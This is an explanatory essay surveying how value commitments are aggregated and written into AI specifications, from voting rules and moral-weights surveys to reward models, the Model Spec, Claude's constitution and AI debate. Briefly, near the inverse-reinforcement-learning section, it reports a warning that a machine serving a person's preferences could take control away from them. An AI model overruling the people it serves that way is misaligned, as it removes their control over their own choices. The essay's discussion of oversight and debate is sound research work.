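GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 for a project intended partly to find out whether better questions would help. In 2025 IDinsight ran pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers asked respondents to explain the choices back to them, gave them time to think and asked how certain they were. Interviewers also warned respondents that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and tried methods that reward honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. Roughly a quarter of the Kenyan sample said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of additional cash transfers. IDinsight concluded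 that the 2019 method was still the best available for this trade-off.

Some of these refusals are probably real answers. A person can believe that no amount of extra income justifies letting a child die, and accept that a charity should then spend nothing on raising incomes while it could still save a life. Other refusals may be failures of measurement, because respondents may not want to seem callous or may not believe that anyone really faces such a choice. When IDinsight asked about giving up one young woman's access to family planning, nearly everyone refused any amount of cash. Taken literally, this means her access matters more than lifting any number of families out of poverty. It seems unlikely that nearly everyone believes that, so the format of the question probably produced some of the refusals.

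An interviewer could help tell these cases apart by asking a few more questions, such as whether the respondent would still refuse if some families used the cash to buy medicine that saved their children. Someone who changes their answer had refused because of a factual belief about what cash does. Someone who replies that nobody should make such choices has answered a question about procedure, and an analyst who turns that reply into a number is inventing the number. GiveWell still needs to get a weight from somewhere, but it can report how many people rejected the exercise.

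### Why the voting rule is itself a choice

A council could avoid these interviews by holding a vote. Suppose 100 residents rank the three road safety measures like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Lower limit | Crossing | Cameras |
| 35 | Cameras | Crossing | Lower limit |
| 25 | Crossing | Cameras | Lower limit |

If the measure with the most first choices wins, the council lowers the limit. If the council holds a runoff between the top two, the crossing's 25 supporters switch to cameras, which win by 60 to 40. If the winner is the measure that beats each of the others head-to-head, the crossing wins, by 60 to 40 against the lower limit and 65 to 35 against cameras. Each rule picks a different measure, even though the residents' views are the same in all three cases.

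Comparing options in pairs doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a third of residents rank the limit first, then cameras, then the crossing; another third rank cameras first, then the crossing, then the limit; and the rest rank the crossing first, then the limit, then cameras. Two thirds then prefer the limit to cameras, two thirds prefer cameras to the crossing, and two thirds prefer the crossing to the limit. The town's preferences form a cycle, so no measure beats both of the others, even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

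In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no cleverer rule for combining rankings avoids all such trouble. He set out conditions that seem reasonable:

- The rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
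- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two voters and at least three options. Roughly, the third condition requires the rule to rank each pair of options separately, and the results may not fit together into one order. The only way to guarantee that they fit, while respecting unanimous preferences, is to copy one person's ranking.

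Counting first choices breaks the third condition. In the table, the lower limit finishes ahead of cameras by 40 to 35, but if the council withdrew the crossing, cameras would win by 60 to 40. Under this rule, adding or removing an option can change the order of the others, while head-to-head votes may produce no winner. Deciding which fault is worse is a value commitment, and the council should make it before seeing any ballots, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours their side.

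The theorem does not make every vote arbitrary. If residents vote on how many hours of travel a life counts for, and each prefers figures closer to their own, the median resident's figure beats or ties with any other in a head-to-head vote, and no cycle can occur. A town may therefore find it easier to vote on this figure than on packages of road safety measures.

### Fair principles over true ones

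Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that AI designers should look for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, rather than try to identify the true moral principles and build them into AI systems. His reason is that even if designers became very confident in one moral theory, other people would still disagree with it. A similar argument could answer a realist about value who objects that a vote can give the wrong answer.

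Gabriel suggests three ways to find principles for AI. Designers could look for principles that different moral traditions already share. Human rights are a promising case, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found justifications for them. Designers could also use John Rawls's veil of ignorance and ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would be or which moral views they would hold. Gabriel thinks people would then want AI to be safe, under human control and widely beneficial. Finally, designers could combine people's actual views, preferably through voting and broad deliberation.

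This case is strongest as an argument about what designers are entitled to impose. A doctor who is right about a treatment still needs the patient's consent, and a designer who is right about a weight might not be entitled to impose it. But "fair" and "reasonable" are evaluative words too, and somebody has to decide whose views are too unreasonable to count. Gabriel's proposal replaces a commitment about values with one about procedures. People may find procedures easier to agree on, at least until two principles they all accept conflict.

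### Public input on how AI systems behave

AI companies have mostly settled such questions by expert choice. For example, in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping his employer, Anthropic, write the constitution for its AI, Claude. An AI constitution is a document of principles that developers use in training.

Companies have also experimented with asking the public. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles. Researchers trained a model on the resulting public constitution and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) judges that the public version performed at least as well, but points out that the method is a kind of majority rule, so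 the winning principles would govern the model even for users who had rejected them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

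OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, refused one on political content tailored to particular people, and deferred one on erotica. There was a good reason not to adopt everything, because participants had judged single conversations, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored political message may not have thought about millions of them. But OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals, so they had no chance to consider that argument.

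In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released data on the reasons behind the participants' rankings (*CoVal*). For each of 986 requests, participants had rated criteria for what a response should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full version has about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. A shorter version usually keeps four popular, compatible criteria per request.

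The shorter version can hide a dispute from a developer who reads nothing else. In one request, a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. Neither criterion is among the final four, which include warning about the legal risks and challenging sexist stereotypes.

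The scoring method for the full version also contains a voting rule. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 and nobody else saw. Hitzig and colleagues say that other rules may be better and released the data so that people could try them. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the order of two responses in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they reflect the crowd's preferences better than any one member's.

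Surveys like these record each person's views separately. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, helps a group to deliberate. One AI model drafts group statements from the members' written opinions, and another predicts which drafts they will endorse. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many members held them, but the revised drafts gave minority opinions extra weight. Whether that is a flaw or a protection depends on what one thinks minorities are owed.

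A statement can also be too easy to agree on. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions of rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. This produced more disagreement because more money for one priority meant less for another.

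In nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, agents moved the result closer to what their simulated person wanted if that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents who spoke later also had more influence, and none of these advantages depends on having better reasons.

Then 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and decided alone. They thought the first two were about equally fair. No one discussed the budgets with other humans, and participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer a human discussion to having an agent represent them. The study did not set a real budget.

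In all these exercises, the participants advised and a company or research team decided what happened next. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that only public institutions can properly authorise the principles that govern AI. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens help draft and revise these principles for state-backed models, and Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. These proposals would give participants a better claim to decide, but they would still need a rule for when participants disagree.

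### When neither option is better

Some commitments don't need one answer for everybody. A town has to set one speed limit for a road, but donors can use their own weights and people can adjust how a chatbot talks to them. Leaving the choice to individuals avoids the question of who may decide for others, but it doesn't help an individual decide when the reasons on both sides don't seem to settle the matter.

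Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that in such cases neither option is better, yet they are not equally good. Suppose you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet, so they were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks that many choices between careers or places to live have this structure.

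One alternative explanation is that you don't know which is better, but Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Another is that "better" is too vague to give an answer. Chang replies that it would then be reasonable to settle the matter arbitrarily, which does not fit how people experience choosing a career. The second reply is less convincing, since people may agonise over a career because so much depends on it, even if "better career" is vague.

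Chang argues that a person can settle a hard choice by committing to an option. Someone choosing between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives them a new reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains that people can also drift into an option without committing, as when they slide into a relationship. Chang thinks tossing a coin is never an appropriate way to settle a hard choice, though it is fine for a pure convention. A small improvement to one option can help tell the two apart. If free parking at one of two jobs would settle the choice, the jobs were probably about equally good. If it would make no difference, the choice may be a hard one.

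A person makes this kind of commitment alone, and no one else needs to recognise it. It can explain how someone settles on a career, but not how a councillor's commitment to one weight could bind residents who have committed to a different one. The council still needs a procedure that those residents have reason to accept.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and put them to people instead of forcing a ranking. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives cannot recognise when options are incommensurable, and that in many settings keeping a human involved will not solve the problem.

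*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows users some of the choices behind an answer. Someone who asks whether we should fear death might first have to decide whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else, and can later go back to see where the other option leads. The 15 people who tried the system on philosophy, poetry or rules for AI behaviour said it helped them see and explore such decisions. These are self-reports from a small group, and they don't show whether anyone chose better. The system also generates the list of decisions, with checks that domain experts helped design, so a user who relies on it may never consider a choice it leaves out.

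## Writing specifications and collecting training data for AI systems

However people settle a value commitment, an AI developer has to turn the result into a specification, the written rules, training labels and reward signals that set out how a system should behave. Suppose a developer writes this rule for a chatbot: "Answer a question about medication if answering does more good than harm." Suppose also that of every 10,000 people who ask whether they can take two common medicines together, 2,000 avoid a minor harm because of the answer, such as a night of needless pain, while another 3 misread it and suffer a serious harm, such as liver damage.

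Both counts are answers to factual subquestions. To compare them, the developer has to make a value commitment by choosing a weight w, the number of minor harms that are as bad as one serious harm. Answering does more good than harm if 2,000 > 3w, which means w must be below about 667. Someone who thinks a serious harm is as bad as 300 minor ones should want the chatbot to answer, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 1,000 should not.

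The wording of the warning with the answer is mostly a convention. "Ask a pharmacist if you are unsure" and "If in doubt, check with a pharmacist" would probably work equally well, and the developer only needs to use one consistently so that users recognise it. If one wording led fewer people to misread the answer, the choice would affect the number of serious harms and would no longer be purely conventional.

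Now suppose the developer gives the rule, as a single instruction, to annotators, the people who label or rank examples for training. Three of them reject the same response:

| Annotator | Serious harms expected per 10,000 | Weight | Reason for rejecting the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1,000 | The harm (3,000) exceeds the benefit (2,000) |
| Second | 10 | 300 | The harm (3,000) exceeds the benefit (2,000) |
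| Third | 3 | 300 | The warning comes at the end instead of the beginning |

The training data contain three identical rejections. If good evidence shows that the right count is 3, the second annotator should switch to approving the answer and the first should still reject it, but the developer can't tell their labels apart. The third annotator already wanted the chatbot to answer. A model trained on these labels may learn to refuse medication questions, although two of the three annotators would approve of answering once they had the right count and a warning in the right place.

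The labels are also hard to update. If clearer packaging cut the serious harms from 3 to 1, the break-even weight would rise to 2,000. A developer who had recorded a weight of 1,000 could see immediately that the chatbot should start answering. A developer who had kept only the labels would have to pay for new ones. A better record has three separate entries: the estimates with their sources and dates, the weight with a note of who set it, and the standard warning.

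### Goals that behaviour cannot reveal

Developers can try to learn a weight from what people do instead of writing it down. In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes someone's actions and infers the goals that would explain them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this requires a prior assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals.

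Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three things. The policy, π, is what the person does in every situation. The reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the process that turns the person's wants into actions, including their biases and lapses. So p(R) = π, and an observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would not help.

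Take a patient who should swallow a blood pressure pill every evening and does so on some evenings but not others. Most people would say that the patient wants to stay healthy and sometimes forgets. But three stranger explanations predict exactly the same evenings:

| Explanation | Score for what the patient actually does | Score for anything else | How the patient chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a goal | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
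| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Acts the same way whatever the scores |

The rational explanation is that the patient wanted to miss every pill they missed, while the anti-rational one is that every evening they wanted to do the opposite of what they did. If the patient would act the same way whatever the scores were, they could have any goal or none. This last case is enough to prove the basic theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

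An AI that tries to help could make a serious mistake. A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the AI does, some goal compatible with the patient's behaviour would make the AI's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

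1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer who has the policy can build each of the three strange explanations with a few extra lines, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy does, then pick the highest score". Each is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
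3. The sensible explanation needs more information. It has to specify which missed pills were lapses, and how far tiredness or a change of routine makes lapses likelier.
4. Reversing the sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner. The result is a patient who wants to be ill and pursues that goal so badly that they take many of their pills.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, including Slovic and Tversky's experiment showing people arguments about Allais's lotteries. If someone found a short formula for human rationality, the third step would be false, but the fourth would still hold, because the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer than the sensible one.

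The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible. Measures of simplicity that also count a program's running time lead to much the same result.

The observer therefore needs a normative assumption, which is a premise, not supplied by the behaviour itself, about what counts as an error or a goal. An example is that missing a pill through forgetfulness does not show that the patient wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They also conclude that people must share many normative assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

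Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose the patient takes the pill on 40% of evenings. The value of taking it minus the value of skipping it is then ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, so the software infers that the patient would rather skip it. But suppose that on evenings when a phone reminder goes off, the patient takes the pill 95% of the time. The difference is then ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 in favour of the pill. We can't tell from the choices alone which set reflects what the patient wants, so somebody has to decide whether the reminder corrects a lapse or nags the patient into compliance.

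### Ways around the theorem

The theorem still applies if we ask the patient, because what people say is part of their behaviour. "I forgot" is evidence of a lapse only if patients usually report their lapses correctly. That is a reasonable assumption in most cases, though patients who dislike a drug's side effects may also say they forgot.

Another reply is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of the procedure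 represented each. That would be hard to work out for a human brain.

Later researchers tried to learn people's errors along with their goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had software learn how simulated agents plan. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations it required lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) proved that even a slightly wrong assumption about how goals lead to behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred goals.

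Language models may make the problem less severe in practice. Human writing often describes people forgetting, regretting and making excuses, so a model trained on it can interpret a missed pill much as most readers would. The theorem still holds, because the model gets its normative assumptions from the people who wrote the text. But with those assumptions in place, developers rarely have to choose between interpreting the patient as sensible and interpreting them as secretly wanting to be ill. Cases are harder when people's own assumptions differ, such as whether someone who keeps smoking is making a mistake.

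The assumption also affects how much an AI may do against a person's apparent wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine built to serve someone's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them if they were irrational. The more of a patient's behaviour a developer classifies as error, the more often the system will have grounds to overrule the patient. Developers should therefore write this assumption down next to the weights so that patients and doctors can object to it.

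### Facts plus a rule

Developers can also collect judgments from annotators directly. They can ask annotators only about facts and have software apply the rule, as in the medication example. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same results as asking people if the rule has been broken.

The researchers invented four simple rules, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. Some participants were shown the features but not the rule, and ticked the features present in each item. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant had ticked any of them. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item under each set of instructions.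 In all, 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada took part, some of them in a further version of the experiment.

| Rule | Banned features | Extra violations when people judged only the features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
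| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative about personal characteristics such as race or religion; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

People were less likely to judge that an item broke a rule than to judge that it had the features that would make it break the rule, although the two methods should logically agree. The methods gave significantly different results for 38% of the meal images and for 63% of the images of meals that people found hard to classify, but for only 3.5% of the comments overall.

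Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Participants who judged the features might have lacked context, so the researchers gave another group that context, telling them, for example, that the question was whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". This group's answers still differed from those of people who judged whether an item broke the rule. Changing the order of the questions made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead.

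The gap carried over to AI models, which predicted people's direct judgments less accurately and wrongly reported more violations when trained on the factual labels. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgments improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%, although results for comments varied a good deal.

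This is a problem for anyone who wants to split value judgments into parts, because the parts did not add up to the judgment people made. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging whether someone has broken a rule is a holistic process that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying the rule. More specifically, they also suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation, unlike a merely inaccurate description, can hurt somebody.

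If that explanation is right, the analysis left out how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best answer to "Is it large?" is yes, because 60% is more than half. If wrongly condemning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly clearing it, the participant should find a violation only when p > 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the dog is large. This means p must be above two thirds, so at 60% the participant should say that the dog doesn't break the rule. Facts and a rule would then reproduce the judgment, as long as the rule stated how sure an annotator has to be.

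The features were also vague. "Large" and "high sugar content" require a cut-off, and people may set it higher when a penalty depends on it. Vagueness alone doesn't explain the result, since it would affect both groups equally, but it lets people be lenient. A fairer test of the method would use exact features like "weighs over 25 kilograms" and vary the penalty. If the gap shrank with exact features and grew with harsher penalties, the missing weight would be a good explanation. If it did neither, the holistic account would look stronger.

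Until someone knows which is right, a developer who separates the questions should also ask some annotators for a direct judgment and compare the results. For the medication rule, one group could estimate how many people would misread each answer, and another could say whether the chatbot should give it. Direct judgments can reflect prejudice as well as mercy, so they aren't automatically better. But a large gap between the results shows that people aren't applying the rule as written. Balagopalan and colleagues also want developers to disclose the exact questions they asked annotators, because a model trained on descriptions may be too harsh when someone uses it to enforce a rule.

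### The voting rule in preference data

Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses and pick the better one. Software called a reward model gives each response a score that predicts these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Annotators disagree, and the procedure combines their choices without anyone deciding how it should do so.

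Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward models in effect use the Borda count, an old voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last. Suppose the chatbot can give a full answer about the two medicines (A), give general advice and refer the user to a pharmacist (B), or refuse (C):

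| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60% who rank A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40% who rank B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

A reward model is usually fitted by assuming that the probability of response A beating response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are their scores. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 140, and C wins 40. These are also the Borda totals, because each voter gives an option one point for every other option it beats, so the reward model ranks the responses as a Borda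 count would. The fitted scores predict that B would beat A about 58% of the time, but B won only 40% of their comparisons.

B may still be the right choice. Nobody ranks it last, and a developer could reasonably favour a compromise everyone can accept over an answer that 40% consider worse than refusing. But this is an argument about fairness, which a developer who simply trains on the pooled data has not considered.

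The result also depends on which responses the annotators see. If the software never generates refusals, only A and B remain, and A wins by 60 to 40. Arrow's third condition was meant to exclude this weakness. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to rank B last, A would win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data. This includes differences in annotators' values and in their instructions, as when some are told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that annotators were applying different standards. In experiments with chatbots, this method detected mixed standards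 in the data. Avoiding responses with a low score anywhere in their range also made the chatbots harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

A wide range doesn't show whether annotators disagree about the facts, how to weigh them or the wording. For the medication question, the developer would need to ask the 40% why they rank a full answer last. If they expect 10 serious harms where the evidence shows 3, the developer can correct their estimate before anyone votes. If they accept the figure of 3 but give serious harm more weight, the developer has to choose a voting rule and should publish it.

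### Two companies' rulebooks

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both distinguish some factual questions from contested ones. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

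Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* comes closer to separating facts from value commitments. Anthropic wants Claude to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't like it, and to reserve neutrality mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. This is a sensible guide to when a chatbot should stay neutral, but it groups differences in values with ambiguous evidence. If the evidence about a drug is ambiguous, Claude can explain which study would settle the question, whereas no study would settle how many minor harms are as bad as one serious harm.

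Anthropic also avoids committing to a theory of metaethics. It uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to involve, and wants Claude to approach moral questions as rigorously and humbly as open empirical ones. This approach fits Wei Dai's advice not to build on controversial philosophy. It leaves open whether someone thinking carefully about a weight would discover an answer or only a preference.

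OpenAI and Anthropic treat defaults similarly. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers can adjust the model's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it within the developers' limits. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, only OpenAI can issue "root" rules. Users have to override a user-level principle explicitly, while a guideline can give way to what the context implies. Anthropic has similar layers, along with a few absolute prohibitions. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions a ban on helping with biological weapons and describes the constitution as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles.

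These levels determine who can change a rule, but not what kind of rule it is. A formatting default is a conventional choice, and nobody has much reason to object if a user changes it. A default of not taking sides on abortion is a value commitment, and a default about which medicines are safe together should depend on evidence, whatever the user prefers. If a company labels all three "defaults", a reader can't tell which should be revised in light of a new study and which should be argued about publicly.

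The patient's missed pills raised the question of how far a model should act on what it thinks someone really wants, and OpenAI does address it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, for example before sending an angry email. The model can raise these points but should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This limits the damage from a wrong normative assumption, because a user who really wants to send the email still can.

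Neither company gives a number for weighing harms like those in the medication example. Anthropic suggests a similar exercise, in which Claude considers all the people who might plausibly send a given message and asks which way of responding would be best overall, but it leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. This is understandable, because harms vary too much for one table of weights, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know or challenge the weight the model applies.

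A company could use well-chosen examples to narrow down the weight without stating it. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples reveal little about difficult cases. In the medication case, an example in which answering helps 2,000 people and seriously harms none is compatible with any weight. Suppose a company published two examples in which answering helps 2,000 people, and wanted the model to answer if 3 people would be seriously harmed but refuse if 6 would. Readers could then work out that the company counts one serious harm as somewhere between 333 and 667 minor ones. They would still have to test whether the model behaves that way, since OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

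## Checking an AI system's value judgments part by part

Once a developer has written a specification, somebody still has to check how the system actually behaves. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check a system's outputs and reasons. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to go ahead and take two common medicines together. Overseers who ask only whether this was good advice may disagree for several reasons at once, as annotators do. It is easier to divide the advice into parts and check each one separately:

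| Part of the advice | What to check | Who can check or change it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the combination causes serious harm | Whether the figure is right | A pharmacist, or software that looks it up in trusted data |
| How much harm is worth accepting | Whether the chatbot used the agreed weight | Any tester can check this, but only the people entitled to set the weight can change it |
| The wording of the warning | Whether the standard wording appears | Simple software |

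If only the user bears the risk, the user is probably the one entitled to set the weight. The agreed procedure determines who sets it when one rule covers everybody.

Whether a chatbot applies a particular weight is a factual question that testers can check by giving it sample cases, even though no test can show that the weight is right. If the agreed weight is 300 minor harms to one serious harm, for example, the chatbot should choose to spare 2,000 people a minor harm rather than spare 6 others a serious one. If 7 others would suffer the serious harm, it should spare them instead.

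*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends a similar order of work. Designers first establish what information a judgment needs and whether the system's own records can supply it, then decide who checks and how often, and finally decide who may revise the goal. A chatbot's records would show what it told users about the medicines but not who later became ill, so its overseers would also need hospital data.

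The factual parts of a value judgment are easiest to check when an accepted answer already exists. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI graders who had the official answer to a question did just as well without detailed marking criteria. Without the official answer as well, they failed on questions they could check only against that answer, but not on mathematics and civics questions they could work out themselves. The weight given to a consideration has no official answer until someone with the authority to set it has done so.

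### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the purest form of this division of labour, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In this system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of how well the country is doing. Speculators then bet on how high the measure will be with and without a proposed policy. The government adopts the policy if the market prices imply that it would raise the measure. Bets on the option not taken are cancelled and refunded. Speculators with better information can profit by correcting the prices, whatever they think of the policy.

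The main objection is that people who want a particular policy will fight over the measure used to judge it. In the town council's example, the lower speed limit is better only if a life counts for more than 500,000 hours of travel. Even if every trader accepts the figures for deaths and delay, the council will adopt the lower limit if the official measure counts a life as 600,000 hours and reject it if the measure counts a life as 400,000.

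A defender of futarchy can reply that this is an improvement, because residents would at least argue about the weight openly. But the representatives must also choose what to leave out of the measure. If it counts deaths but not injuries, the market will favour policies that save a few hours even if they cause many broken legs. Some commitments are also hard to express as a quantity, such as the view that a council must never make one group of children less safe to benefit drivers.

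The betting half has a problem too, because prices that predict deaths accurately can still mislead the council about which limit to choose. If the council would lower the limit only after a run of bad crashes, traders may expect more deaths in the years when the limit is 30, even if the lower limit prevents deaths.

### Debates about facts and values

A bet needs an outcome to settle it, but an overseer often has to judge an AI system's claim today while knowing less than the system does. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Irving and Amanda Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this depends on how well people judge debates. Language models were then too weak to debate well, so Irving and Askell suggested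 experiments with people as the debaters. Models can now argue both sides, and researchers have begun to test whether judges' existing beliefs decide the result.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease after either a debate between two AI models or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The researchers grouped judges by whether they began with a correct general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, and then asked them about a more specific claim. The table shows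 how often judges chose the right answer before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views (Rahman and colleagues) | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views (Rahman and colleagues) | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Correct general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
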